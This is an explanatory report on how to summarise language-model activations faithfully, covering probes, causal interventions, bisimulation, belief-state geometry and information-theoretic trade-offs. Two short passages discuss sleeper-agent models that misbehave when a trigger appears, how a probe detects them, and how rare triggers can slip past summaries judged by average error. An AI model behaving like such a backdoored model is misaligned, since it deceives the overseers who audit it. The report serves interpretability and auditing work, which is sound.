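# Faithful summaries of neural network activations: keeping the distinctions that later computation uses

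## What are activations, and why summarise them?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the lists before it. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. They contain the information the network has computed so far about its input, so they interest anyone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, or whether it represents something that its output does not show. But the lists are very long, and each number means almost nothing on its own. Researchers therefore replace them with something shorter, such as a label, a few named features or an English sentence. Any such summary loses information, and its value depends on whether its users needed what was lost.

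### One prompt through a language model

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open language model from Google with 34 layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. At every position it keeps a vector of 2,560 numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position.

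Each layer adds to the vector and leaves the old contents in the sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention step and m(ℓ) from a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. At the word "is", the attention step gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from them. Later positions never feed back into earlier ones. The small network, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, often supplies stored facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, which yields one score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.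 For the Dallas prompt, "Austin" gets 92 per cent.

In a language model, an activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The downstream computation is everything the network computes from it afterwards. To see what the activations held, Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that replaces all the remaining layers with one averaged linear map and lists the words an activation most inclines the model to produce. At the "Dallas" position, the lens ranks "Texas" highly from layer 6, although "Dallas" stays on top for many more layers. At the final position, the top word is "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that. The model seems to identify the state, carry it to the end of the sentence and retrieve the capital there.

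A list of words cannot establish that, so researchers test it by changing an activation, running the rest of the network and seeing what changes. At "Dallas", in layer 21, Zahedi and colleagues removed the vector's component in the "Texas" direction and added a stronger one in the "California" direction. The answer became "Sacramento", at 89 per cent. Across similar questions, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. "Texas" was just as easy to read at the final position, but their edits showed that the model did not use it there. The tidy story is therefore wrong about where the lookup gets its input, at least in this one small model and for single-token answers.

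The prompt comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced it through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They too replaced Texas with California and got Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that coexists with the two-step route, so even "Dallas, therefore Texas, therefore Austin" simplifies what that model does.

### Why nobody can read the raw numbers

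In a model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, a nine-word prompt of ten tokens produces about 870,000 numbers in the residual stream alone. The greater difficulty is that these numbers do not each stand for one thing. If they did, a computer could search them despite their quantity.

Single neurons in neural networks tend to be polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise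 without it. In the residual stream, no operation singles out the individual axes. One could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the weights to match and get the same computation, so there is no particular reason to expect any single number in the vector to have a meaning of its own.

Larger parts of the network are not much better as units of analysis. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention step) are also polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse to match the network's natural divisions.

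A usable account therefore has to leave out most of the detail, since a description that kept all 2,560 numbers would just repeat the activation. Some detail is safe to drop because later computation no longer depends on it. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma a series of country-and-capital examples ending in "Russia", then overwrote the activation at "Russia" with the one from a matching prompt about Japan. When they did this at layers up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it still answered "Moscow", because later positions had already picked up the information used for the answer, so the difference between Russia and Japan at that position no longer affected it.

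### Summaries and their consumers

A summary is a function that maps each activation to something smaller, which can be a class label such as "Texas", a few features with their strengths, or a text. A consumer is anything that takes an activation or its summary as input and acts on it. Any summary treats some different activations as the same, but the methods in this report try to give two activations the same summary only when the consumer would behave the same way on both.

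The network's own later layers can use a summary, and so can an outside party such as a safety auditor, an engineer or a second AI model. The later layers have fixed weights, and anyone with access to the model can put a summarised activation back into the network, run those layers and observe the result. An outside party's needs depend on its question and on what it already knows, so running the original network cannot determine them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, lists questions an auditor might ask: what information is present, what hidden variable may be influencing a response, and whether the model represents something it does not reveal in text. It also warns that the answering model is itself trained and may have picked up shortcuts or blind spots.

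Many current summaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the difference between this sum and the original activation and the use of many directions at once, in the hope that each direction will stand for one recognisable thing.

Researchers usually measure how closely rebuilt activations match the originals by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) defines FVE as the share of the variation across a set of activations that the reconstructions capture. Perfect reconstructions score 1, and using the average activation for every reconstruction scores 0.

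FVE measures the distance between vectors, but not how much that distance affects the model's output. The swaps that Zahedi and colleagues made on country-and-capital prompts moved the activation by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length, yet at the best layer they changed the answer for 73 per cent of pairs. Five per cent of the length is only 0.25 per cent of the squared length, so a reconstruction could miss a difference of that size and still score well. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million directions. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

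To measure this kind of damage, researchers compare the network's output probabilities before and after the replacement, commonly using KL divergence. This is the average of log(p/q), weighted by p, where p is the original probability of each output and q is the new one. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. However, it can also be small when the model's preferred answer changes. If the probabilities of two answers shift from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, the preferred answer reverses, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural).

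### Decodable, used, needed

People often confuse three questions about an activation: what can be decoded from it, what the network uses from it, and what a reader needs to make a decision.

Decoding usually means training a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the original text or image. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output depends only on the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error, yet changing that unit's value never changes the output.

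Trained networks behave this way as well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black squares and rectangles, then copied activations between pictures with different counts. In the final layers, a probe on an object's position could read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying that activation had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying an activation from a two-object picture to the same object in a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe's poor accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an activation is unimportant. The patterns held across 20 pairs of pictures, all of them synthetic.

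To say that a network uses a property is to claim that changing the property would change what the network does. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on classifiers of drone behaviour, defines a classifier as using a property M if setting M to one value by intervention gives a different distribution of outputs from setting it to another. An older technique, used in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), removes the information that a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour suffers. Damage suggests that the model used the information, but a lack of damage is weaker evidence that it didn't, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route.

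The features that align best with a probe can differ from those the model uses, including in cases that matter for safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top hundred features on each list had twelve in common. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that only the probe favoured and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. The mean KL divergence after removing shared features was only 0.11 nats. Part of the gap arose because the ranking ignored how active each feature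 was. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, removing 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe flipped 17.6 per cent of answers. The probe did detect something the model used, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features the model relied on.

A reader can need less than either of these. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input and then to misbehave. A probe built from little more than the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100). That is enough for someone who only wants an alarm, but someone who wants to remove the behaviour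 also needs to know whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe measures.

A summary that scores well may also lack something a reader needs. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. The SAEs trained on pretraining text would be nearly useless to an auditor studying refusals, whatever their FVE.

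The central difficulty is that a summary can be accurate for one purpose and misleading for another. For example, the label "Texas" for Gemma's layer 25 activation at the word "is" correctly shows an auditor that information about the state is present there, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude that editing "Texas" at that point would change the capital. Conversely, suppose that, close to the output, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "the capital of Texas is" lead to the same probabilities for the next word. Labelling both activations "about to say Austin" would lose nothing that the remaining layers use, but an auditor trying to find out whether the model had to work out which state Dallas is in could not tell the two prompts apart.

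## When do two activations count as the same?

Whether a summary may give two activations the same label depends on what will read them. Let g be the function that a consumer computes from an activation, such as the output probabilities that the rest of the network produces from it. Two activations h and h′ are equivalent for g when

g(h) = g(h′)

Two activations count as the same for a later computation g if g gives the same output for both. This rule sorts activations into equivalence classes. A summary is safe for g if it never gives activations from different classes the same label, because the label alone then determines g's output. The smallest safe summary has one label per class.

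Defining g for a language model takes some care because the output also depends on the activations at other positions. One option is to hold the rest of the prompt fixed, so the classes apply only to that prompt. A stricter option requires h and h′ to lead to the same result whatever the other activations are, which gives smaller classes that apply to every prompt.

In *Architecture Before the Formula*, Rosario Freytes (2026) argues that no criterion of equivalence has priority until someone has said what they want to explain. After that, mathematics determines which activations are equivalent. Freytes also proves that where a network stores information can determine which later operations can use it. Suppose a network either mixes a value v into the vector at one token or stores v at a separate token. Both arrangements preserve the information. In the first, an operation confined to the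 one token can draw the same distinctions as attention. In the second, only attention can reach v, so two states that differ only in v are equivalent for the local operation but different for attention.

### Narrower uses give larger classes

Suppose one activation from the Dallas prompt leads Gemma to give "Austin" a probability of 92 per cent, a second leads to "Austin" at 60 per cent, and a third makes "Houston" the most likely word. A consumer that uses exact probabilities must distinguish all three. One that uses only the top token can treat the first two as the same, and a filter that checks only whether the top token names a city in Texas can treat all three as the same.

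Classes grow like this whenever the result of the narrower use depends only on the result of the wider one. The probabilities determine the top token, which determines the filter's answer, so activations that give the same probabilities also give the same top token and the same filter answer. The answer to an auditor's question, such as whether the model had to work out the state, need not depend only on the probabilities, so the question has no fixed place in this order.

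We can count the classes in a small example. Suppose the activation is a pair h = (a, b), where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 3 and all 16 pairs are equally likely. The consumer outputs "yes" when a + b is at least 4, and "no" otherwise.

| Sum a + b | Activations (a, b) | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 1 | no |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 2 | no |
| 2 | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 3 | no |
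| 3 | (0,3), (1,2), (2,1), (3,0) | 4 | no |
| 4 | (1,3), (2,2), (3,1) | 3 | yes |
| 5 | (2,3), (3,2) | 2 | yes |
| 6 | (3,3) | 1 | yes |

The decision divides the pairs into two classes, six "yes" and ten "no", so one bit records everything this consumer uses. A consumer that uses the sum itself has seven classes, one for each row. For both consumers, (0,3) and (3,0) fall in the same class, although a probe could read a and b separately without error.

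### A condition that covers every step

So far g has been a single function from an activation to a result. But a network computes its result in steps, and following the computation requires a summary that still works after the next step. Erik Jenner (2023) proposed a formal condition for such summaries in *Research agenda*, a LessWrong post. The condition applies to computations in general, though Jenner is mainly interested in neural networks.

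A computation, in Jenner's terms, has a set M of memory states and a function f that carries out one step, turning a state m into the next state f(m). Other functions encode the input as a first state, check whether the computation has finished and decode the output. An abstraction is a function A from M to a set M′ of simpler states. Many such functions have nothing to do with how the computation works, so Jenner requires that there be a step f′ on the simpler states for which

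A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every m in M.

Taking a real step with f and then simplifying with A must give the same result as simplifying with A first and then taking a simplified step with f′. Such an f′ exists exactly when A never gives the same label to two states that f sends to states with different labels.

In the small example, let f add 1 to b, or to a if b is already 3, and leave (3,3) unchanged. The sum passes, and its simplified step is f′(s) = s + 1 for s below 6, with f′(6) = 6. The yes-or-no label fails because knowing that the current label is "no" isn't enough to determine the next one. Both (0,0) and (0,3) are labeled "no", but f takes the first to (0,1), which is still a "no", and the second to (1,3), which is a "yes".

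Two useless abstractions meet the condition perfectly. A can leave every state unchanged, with f′ = f, which simplifies nothing. A can also give every state the same label, which f′ maps to itself, but then the summary contains no information. Jenner excludes the first by requiring the abstraction to be minimal under some measure of size or complexity, and the second by requiring it to help predict particular aspects of the output. Jenner concedes that these requirements are vague and that much of the difficulty now lies in making them precise.

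Even together, they do not guarantee that an abstraction shows how a computation works. One of Jenner's examples is the "black box" abstraction, which labels each memory state with the final output that the computation will reach from it. No step changes that eventual output, so f′ leaves the label unchanged and the equation holds exactly. "About to say Austin" is a label of this kind. Jenner later added that a unique minimal abstraction always exists, but did not regard this as important progress. A possible reason is that if the abstraction only has to predict the final output, the minimal one is the black box, which omits all of the internal working.

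Jenner wants to capture how a computation works internally because, for complicated computations, approximating the internal structure may be the most tractable way to approximate behaviour reliably across many inputs. The post supports this hypothesis with little more than intuition and a few examples.

### Splitting classes until they hold

Bisimulation, an older notion from computer science that Jenner lists as closely related, makes the two vague requirements exact. Two states may share a class only if they give the same output and, for each possible input, move to the same class next. The output rule excludes the abstraction with a single label, unless the output never varies. Choosing the coarsest partition that satisfies both rules excludes the one that leaves every state separate, unless no two states behave the same.

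When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the coarsest partition. It first groups states by their current output. It then splits any class whose members move to different classes on the same input, and repeats this step until no more classes split.

*Endpoint Sufficiency Behavioral Quotients* (2026) proves that the procedure stops and that its result is the coarsest bisimulation. The procedure must stop because every round that splits a class adds at least one more, and there can never be more classes than states. The proof that the result is coarsest is by induction. A bisimulation never merges states with different outputs, so it never merges states that the starting partition separates. If the same is true of the partition at some round, any two states the bisimulation merges move to the same classes of that partition, so the next round keeps them together. The procedure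 therefore separates only states that no bisimulation could merge.

In the 16-state example, suppose the input "up" applies the step already described. The input "down" subtracts 1 from b, or from a if b is 0, and leaves (0,0) unchanged. The output is still the yes-or-no decision.

| Round | Classes, by sum |
|---|---|
| Start | 0–3, 4–6 |
| 1 | 0–2, 3, 4, 5–6 |
| 2 | 0–1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

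In the first round, "up" turns a sum of 3 into a "yes" while smaller sums remain "no", so 3 gets its own class. Similarly, "down" separates 4 from 5 and 6. Later rounds use these new classes to separate more sums, until a fourth round changes nothing. The procedure ends with seven classes, one for each sum, even though the output is always "yes" or "no". If "down" can never occur, no later input can turn a "yes" back into a "no", so the sums 4, 5 and 6 stay together and only five classes remain. The right classes therefore depend on which later inputs are possible as well as on the output.

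### Real abstractions leak

Jenner's equation requires exact equality. One commenter on the post thought this was the wrong place to start because "abstractions are almost as a rule leaky", meaning that the details they omit sometimes affect what happens next. The commenter thought the leaks should be the central subject, and that it is a mistake to treat exact cases as true abstractions and the rest as approximations. The commenter estimated a 20 per cent chance that a safety result requiring exact equality would be useful, and guessed that it would leave 90 per cent of the work undone.

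Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction used on a neural network will leak, and the post had already listed approximate consistency as missing from the framework. Jenner gave two reasons for studying the exact case first. First, it is unclear how much difficulty leaks add. Errors might accumulate and grow large, but many problems, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, already arise in the exact case. Second, starting with the exact case is reasonable as long as its lessons carry over to the leaky case. Jenner had begun to study the leaky case and was optimistic that they would.

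Leaks do change the mathematics. If "the same" means "within five percentage points", then h can match h′, and h′ can match h″, while h and h″ are too far apart to match. Near-equality therefore does not sort activations into classes at all. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, replace the classes with distances. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, describes one such bisimulation metric. For two states, and an action taken in each, the distance is

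difference in immediate reward + γ × distance between the distributions of next states

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The distance between next states uses the same metric again, so differences that appear only later still count. Grouping the states at distance zero gives back the coarsest exact bisimulation.

Such metrics also limit how far errors can accumulate. Rosas proves that the error in estimating long-run reward is at most the learning error plus the abstraction error, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a small error can grow at most a hundredfold. This partly supports Jenner's optimism, since the exact theory did carry over to a useful approximate one. However, the guarantee depends on discounting later rewards, and ordinary language-model training does not give later tokens less weight.

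### Why the next token is not enough

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, an activation can affect the next-token prediction at its own position and, through attention, the computation at later positions. The Texas-to-California swap at "Dallas" changed the answer through attention. Two activations that give the same next-token prediction may therefore still differ in ways that the network uses later. Bisimulation applies if we treat the next-token prediction as the output, each arriving token as the input, and everything stored at the positions so far as the state.

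*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple source of text with this property. The source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit without end. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" must have seen the fixed pair, so the next digit is random. A reader who sees "10" has two equally likely explanations. If the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, a 1 comes next. If the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, a 0 comes next. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

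Now suppose the next digit is 0. After "010" the following digit is certain to be 0, and after "100" it is certain to be 1. A summary that merged "01" with "10" because their predictions matched would lose the information needed one digit later.

An ideal predictor of such a source keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state that the source might be in. In the example, the hidden states are "0 comes next", "1 comes next" and "a random digit comes next". Write the belief state as a row of probabilities η. When token x arrives, the new belief state is

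η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where T(x) is a matrix with the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief state determines the probability of every possible continuation. Grouping contexts by those probabilities gives classes that also determine what happens after the next token, and *AI in a vat* (2025) proves that this grouping is itself a bisimulation.

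A transformer need not keep every distinction an ideal predictor must make in any one activation, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens when it is needed. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that ordinary next-token training therefore does not guarantee a belief state at each position. They add a second objective, which trains a small extra network to predict the next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the final-layer activation must contain everything needed to predict the whole future. The two conditions closely match those of bisimulation, since the current activation must determine the correct output and, together with the next token, the next activation.

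Ordinary training can still lead activations to hold such information. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the training signal for an activation into three parts. The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at the same position. The "pre-cached" part comes from later predictions that use the activation through attention. The third part does not pass through the activation but still shapes it, because every position uses the same weights and a feature learned where it is useful also appears where it is not.

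Rofin and colleagues then trained small language models on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part in some of the models. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.29 in those models and 2.53 in the normal ones, so predicting these stories well evidently depends on signals from later tokens. Simple syntax apparently does not, since probes for parts of speech worked about equally well in both kinds of model.

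They also devised a test for models that have finished training. They switched off one SAE feature at a time in Gemma 2 2B and measured the KL divergence at each later prediction. They then divided the total over all later positions by the change at the next token. This ratio shows whether the network uses a feature mainly to predict the next token or mainly to predict later ones. Features with very high or very low ratios were more likely than others to concern code or other formal text. For features with high ratios, comparing only next-token predictions would be an especially poor way to judge whether two activations are equivalent.

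### Which distinctions trained models keep

Shai and colleagues tested whether small transformers represent belief states. They trained the models on text from known sources and fitted a linear map from activations to the belief state that an ideal predictor would have at that point. For a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the map recovered a fractal pattern of belief states from the final layer. Each belief state in Mess3 gives a different next-token prediction, so this result did not show that the model kept more than it needed to predict the next token.

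Their second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to predicting the next token.

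Shai and colleagues found the whole pattern only when they joined the activations of all the layers. The final layer represented it poorly. Equivalence by use explains this loss, since attention at later positions uses the earlier layers, while only the next-token prediction step uses the final layer's output. Two inputs can therefore produce equivalent activations at the last layer but not at any earlier one. This means a summary that keeps every distinction needed at the last layer may omit some that are needed in the middle of the network.

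These sources had three to five hidden states and an alphabet of two or three tokens, and the study showed only that the information was present, not that the model used it. Shai and colleagues also note that natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model could hold only a compressed version. One way to compress it is to track independent parts of the source separately. Ten independent sources with three hidden states each have 59,049 joint states, but a predictor that keeps a separate belief about each source needs only 20 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) pursues this idea, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends it to sources that influence each other. In the second paper's experiments, transformers kept separate beliefs about the coupled sources, and patching could steer the belief about one source individually.

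Evidence from the board game Othello at first seemed to suggest the opposite. Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves now but different ones later. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network to predict moves. They then trained each network further on small sets of randomly labelled boards and checked which boards received the same predictions. All five kinds were more likely to give two different boards the same prediction if the boards had the same legal moves. When trained to write out the board, the networks often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

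In the same year, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game and concluded that they learn the board layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy on an unsupervised test. Rofin and colleagues help to reconcile the two results. They trained probes to read both squares that affected the legal moves and squares that did not. The probes could recover both kinds, but at every layer they did better on the squares that affected the legal moves, and the gap widened with depth. For the other squares, the direct training signal had no measurable effect, but the pre-cached and shared signals still helped the model to learn them. The model therefore keeps distinctions it will need only later, but less reliably. These weakly represented distinctions may have less influence on how a network generalises to a new task, which is what Vafa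 and colleagues measured.

Large models trained on ordinary text can also track belief states for sources that first appear in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. For two of the four families of sources, the activations gave a better estimate of the belief state than the true next-token probabilities could. The result varied for a third family, and the comparison cannot show a difference for the fourth, Mess3.

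Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations to substitute a different belief state at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers. The model's prediction moved towards the one the new belief state implied, which did not happen with random belief states. But a belief state includes the next-token prediction, so the edit could have worked through that part alone. They then changed the belief state without changing the next-token prediction it implied, and probes at later layers detected the change. It is still unresolved whether such edits alter the model's predictions at later positions. In these models, distinctions that matter only later can be decoded, but nobody has yet shown that the models use them.

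*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a model's SAE features for groups that together behave like a belief state. A group can form the right shape by accident if each feature covers a different part of some range. To exclude such cases, the study checked whether a position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one group passed both this check and an intervention test. The check covers only next-token prediction, so even that group is not evidence that the model keeps distinctions for later use.

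## How small can a summary be, and can one serve every use?

The smallest summary that is safe for a consumer has one label for each of that consumer's equivalence classes. This summary can still be far too large. For example, if the consumer uses a language model's exact output probabilities, almost every activation needs its own label because it leads to slightly different probabilities. Any shorter summary introduces some error, and how much a given error matters depends on the consumer.

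### Measuring size in bits

Counting labels is a crude measure of size, because some labels may hardly ever occur. A better one is mutual information, the average number of bits that a summary reveals about the activation:

I(H;Z) = Σ p(h,z) log₂ [ p(h,z) / (p(h) p(z)) ]

Here H is the activation on a random input, Z is its summary, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero when Z is independent of H. When a given activation always gets the same label, the formula reduces to the entropy of the labels, −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

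In the example with 16 equally likely pairs (a, b), recording the whole pair takes 4 bits. The decision "is a + b at least 4?" is yes for six pairs and no for ten, so recording it takes (6/16) log₂(16/6) + (10/16) log₂(16/10), or about 0.95 bits. The table compares several summaries on this decision and on another question, assuming the consumer always makes the best guess the summary allows.

| Summary | Bits | Errors on "is a + b at least 4?" | Errors on "is a at least 2?" |
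|---|---|---|---|
| The pair (a, b) | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| The sum a + b | 2.66 | 0% | 25% |
| The number a | 2 | 25% | 0% |
| The yes/no class | 0.95 | 0% | 25% |
| Nothing | 0 | 37.5% | 50% |

A larger summary can therefore be less useful. Someone who knows only a gets the decision wrong for four of the 16 pairs, although a takes more than twice as many bits as the yes/no class, which gives no errors. Only 0.30 of the 2 bits in a concern the decision. Knowing a is enough to answer the other question perfectly, while the sum, which is larger than a, does no better on that question than the yes/no class.

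### Trading size against error

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek put size and error into a single objective in 1999, in a method called the information bottleneck. It chooses the summary that minimises

I(H;Z) + β · E[KL(p(y|h) ‖ p(y|z))]

The first term is the size of the summary. In the second term, p(y|h) is the distribution of the consumer's output y given the activation h, and p(y|z) is the average of those distributions over all activations with the label z. The expected KL divergence between them is the information about the output that the summary loses. With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits, and β is the most bits worth adding to the summary to keep one more bit of information about the output.

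When β is very large, only activations with the same output distribution share a label, so the labels match the equivalence classes. As β falls, classes with similar outputs start to merge. Suppose two equally likely activations give "Austin" probabilities of 92 and 90 per cent, with all other words grouped as one alternative. A shared label gives 91 per cent for both and loses 0.0009 bits on average, while separate labels take one extra bit whenever either activation occurs. Sharing is therefore better when β is below about 1,100. If the second activation gives "Austin" only 60 per cent, a shared label loses 0.11 bits, and sharing is better only when β is below about 9.

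When β is 1 or less, no summary does better than an empty one, because a summary cannot contain more information about the output than about the activation. In the 16-state example, the activation fully determines the decision, so the best summary is empty for every β below 1 and is the yes/no class for every β above 1.

The size term is necessary because accuracy alone gives no reason to leave anything out. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a summary of everything a program had observed so far to predict the program's rewards and the summary's own next value. They proved that a perfect solution groups histories into a bisimulation, provided that the models can represent such a solution and the training data covers all histories and actions. But a summary that keeps the entire history is also a perfect solution.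 To favor summaries that discard irrelevant detail, they sent the summary through a channel with a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much information it can carry. The noise also makes a perfect solution unattainable, so the method can only approximate the solution described by the theorem.

### Counting only errors that affect a decision

KL divergence is not always the right measure of error. For a consumer that uses only the top word, a tiny divergence can change that word, while a much larger one can leave it the same. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1950s, works with any measure of error, or "distortion". It gives the minimum number of bits needed to keep the average distortion below a chosen limit.

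Let the distortion in the 16-state example be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Keeping errors to a rate D then requires

R(D) = h(0.375) − h(D) bits, for D up to 0.375

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability p. Accepting 10 per cent errors cuts the requirement from 0.95 bits to 0.49. Accepting 25 per cent cuts it to 0.14, about a fourteenth of what a takes for the same error rate. A noisy label achieves this by saying "yes" a quarter of the time and being wrong a quarter of the time, whichever answer it gives.

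Rosas applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, with the bisimulation metric as the distortion. The method gives each label z a representative g(z) and assigns a state h to that label with a probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β · d(h, g(z)))

where p(z) is how common the label is and d is the distance. It then recalculates how common each label is, picks the best representative for each, and repeats until the objective stops improving. A low β spreads each state over many labels, and a high β makes the assignments nearly certain. The full version compresses actions as well as states, and a separate weight sets the price of information about actions.

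Accepting some error allowed much smaller summaries in Rosas's tests. In three small control tasks, exact state bisimulation merged no states. An exact method that could also match actions playing the same role in different states kept 95, 33 and 20 per cent of the state-action pairs. The approximate summaries kept the equivalent of 32, 16 and 13 per cent, and the program still acted optimally. This is possible because acting optimally requires only knowing which action is best, while bisimulation preserves the exact value of every action.

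Only some of Rosas's guarantees apply to a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. In the bound on long-run reward, the learning error disappears because the later layers are already fixed. The abstraction error corresponds to how much the output changes when a representative activation replaces the original. But without the discount that the bound relies on, the KL divergences at successive tokens add up, so an average of at most ε per token guarantees only that the total over n tokens is at most nε.

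The optimality of the trade-off carries over because it doesn't depend on rewards. If the optimisation succeeds, no other summary of the same size has a lower average distortion on the same distribution of inputs. But Rosas's bound on reward requires the worst-case distortion, and the method minimises the average because finding the worst case often takes a lot of computation. Rosas proves that the worst case is at most the average divided by the probability of the rarest state. With 16 equally likely states, the worst case is therefore at most 16 times the average. But a language model's rarest activations have almost no probability, so the limit is too loose to be useful. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger for a sleeper agent, a summary can be wrong about every such prompt and still have an average error rate of one in a million.

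### Why no short summary is best for everyone

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell settled when one source of information is better than another for every possible use. Applied to summaries, the theorem compares Z₁ and Z₂. Call Z₂ a garbling of Z₁ if someone who sees only Z₁ could produce Z₂ from it by discarding detail, adding random noise or both:

p(z₂|h) = Σ p(z₂|z₁) p(z₁|h), summing over z₁

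By Blackwell's theorem, Z₁ is at least as good as Z₂ for every decision problem exactly when Z₂ is a garbling of Z₁. A decision problem is a set of actions with a payoff for each action in each state. The consumer uses the summary to choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

If Z₂ is a garbling of Z₁, anyone with Z₁ can generate Z₂ and act as the holder of Z₂ would, so having Z₁ is never worse. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse geometrically. Each way of acting on Z₁ gives a table of the probability of each action in each state, and these tables form a convex set. If Z₂ is not a garbling of Z₁, some way of acting on Z₂ gives a table outside this set. A flat surface separates that table from the set, and the surface's direction gives payoffs for which having Z₂ is strictly better.

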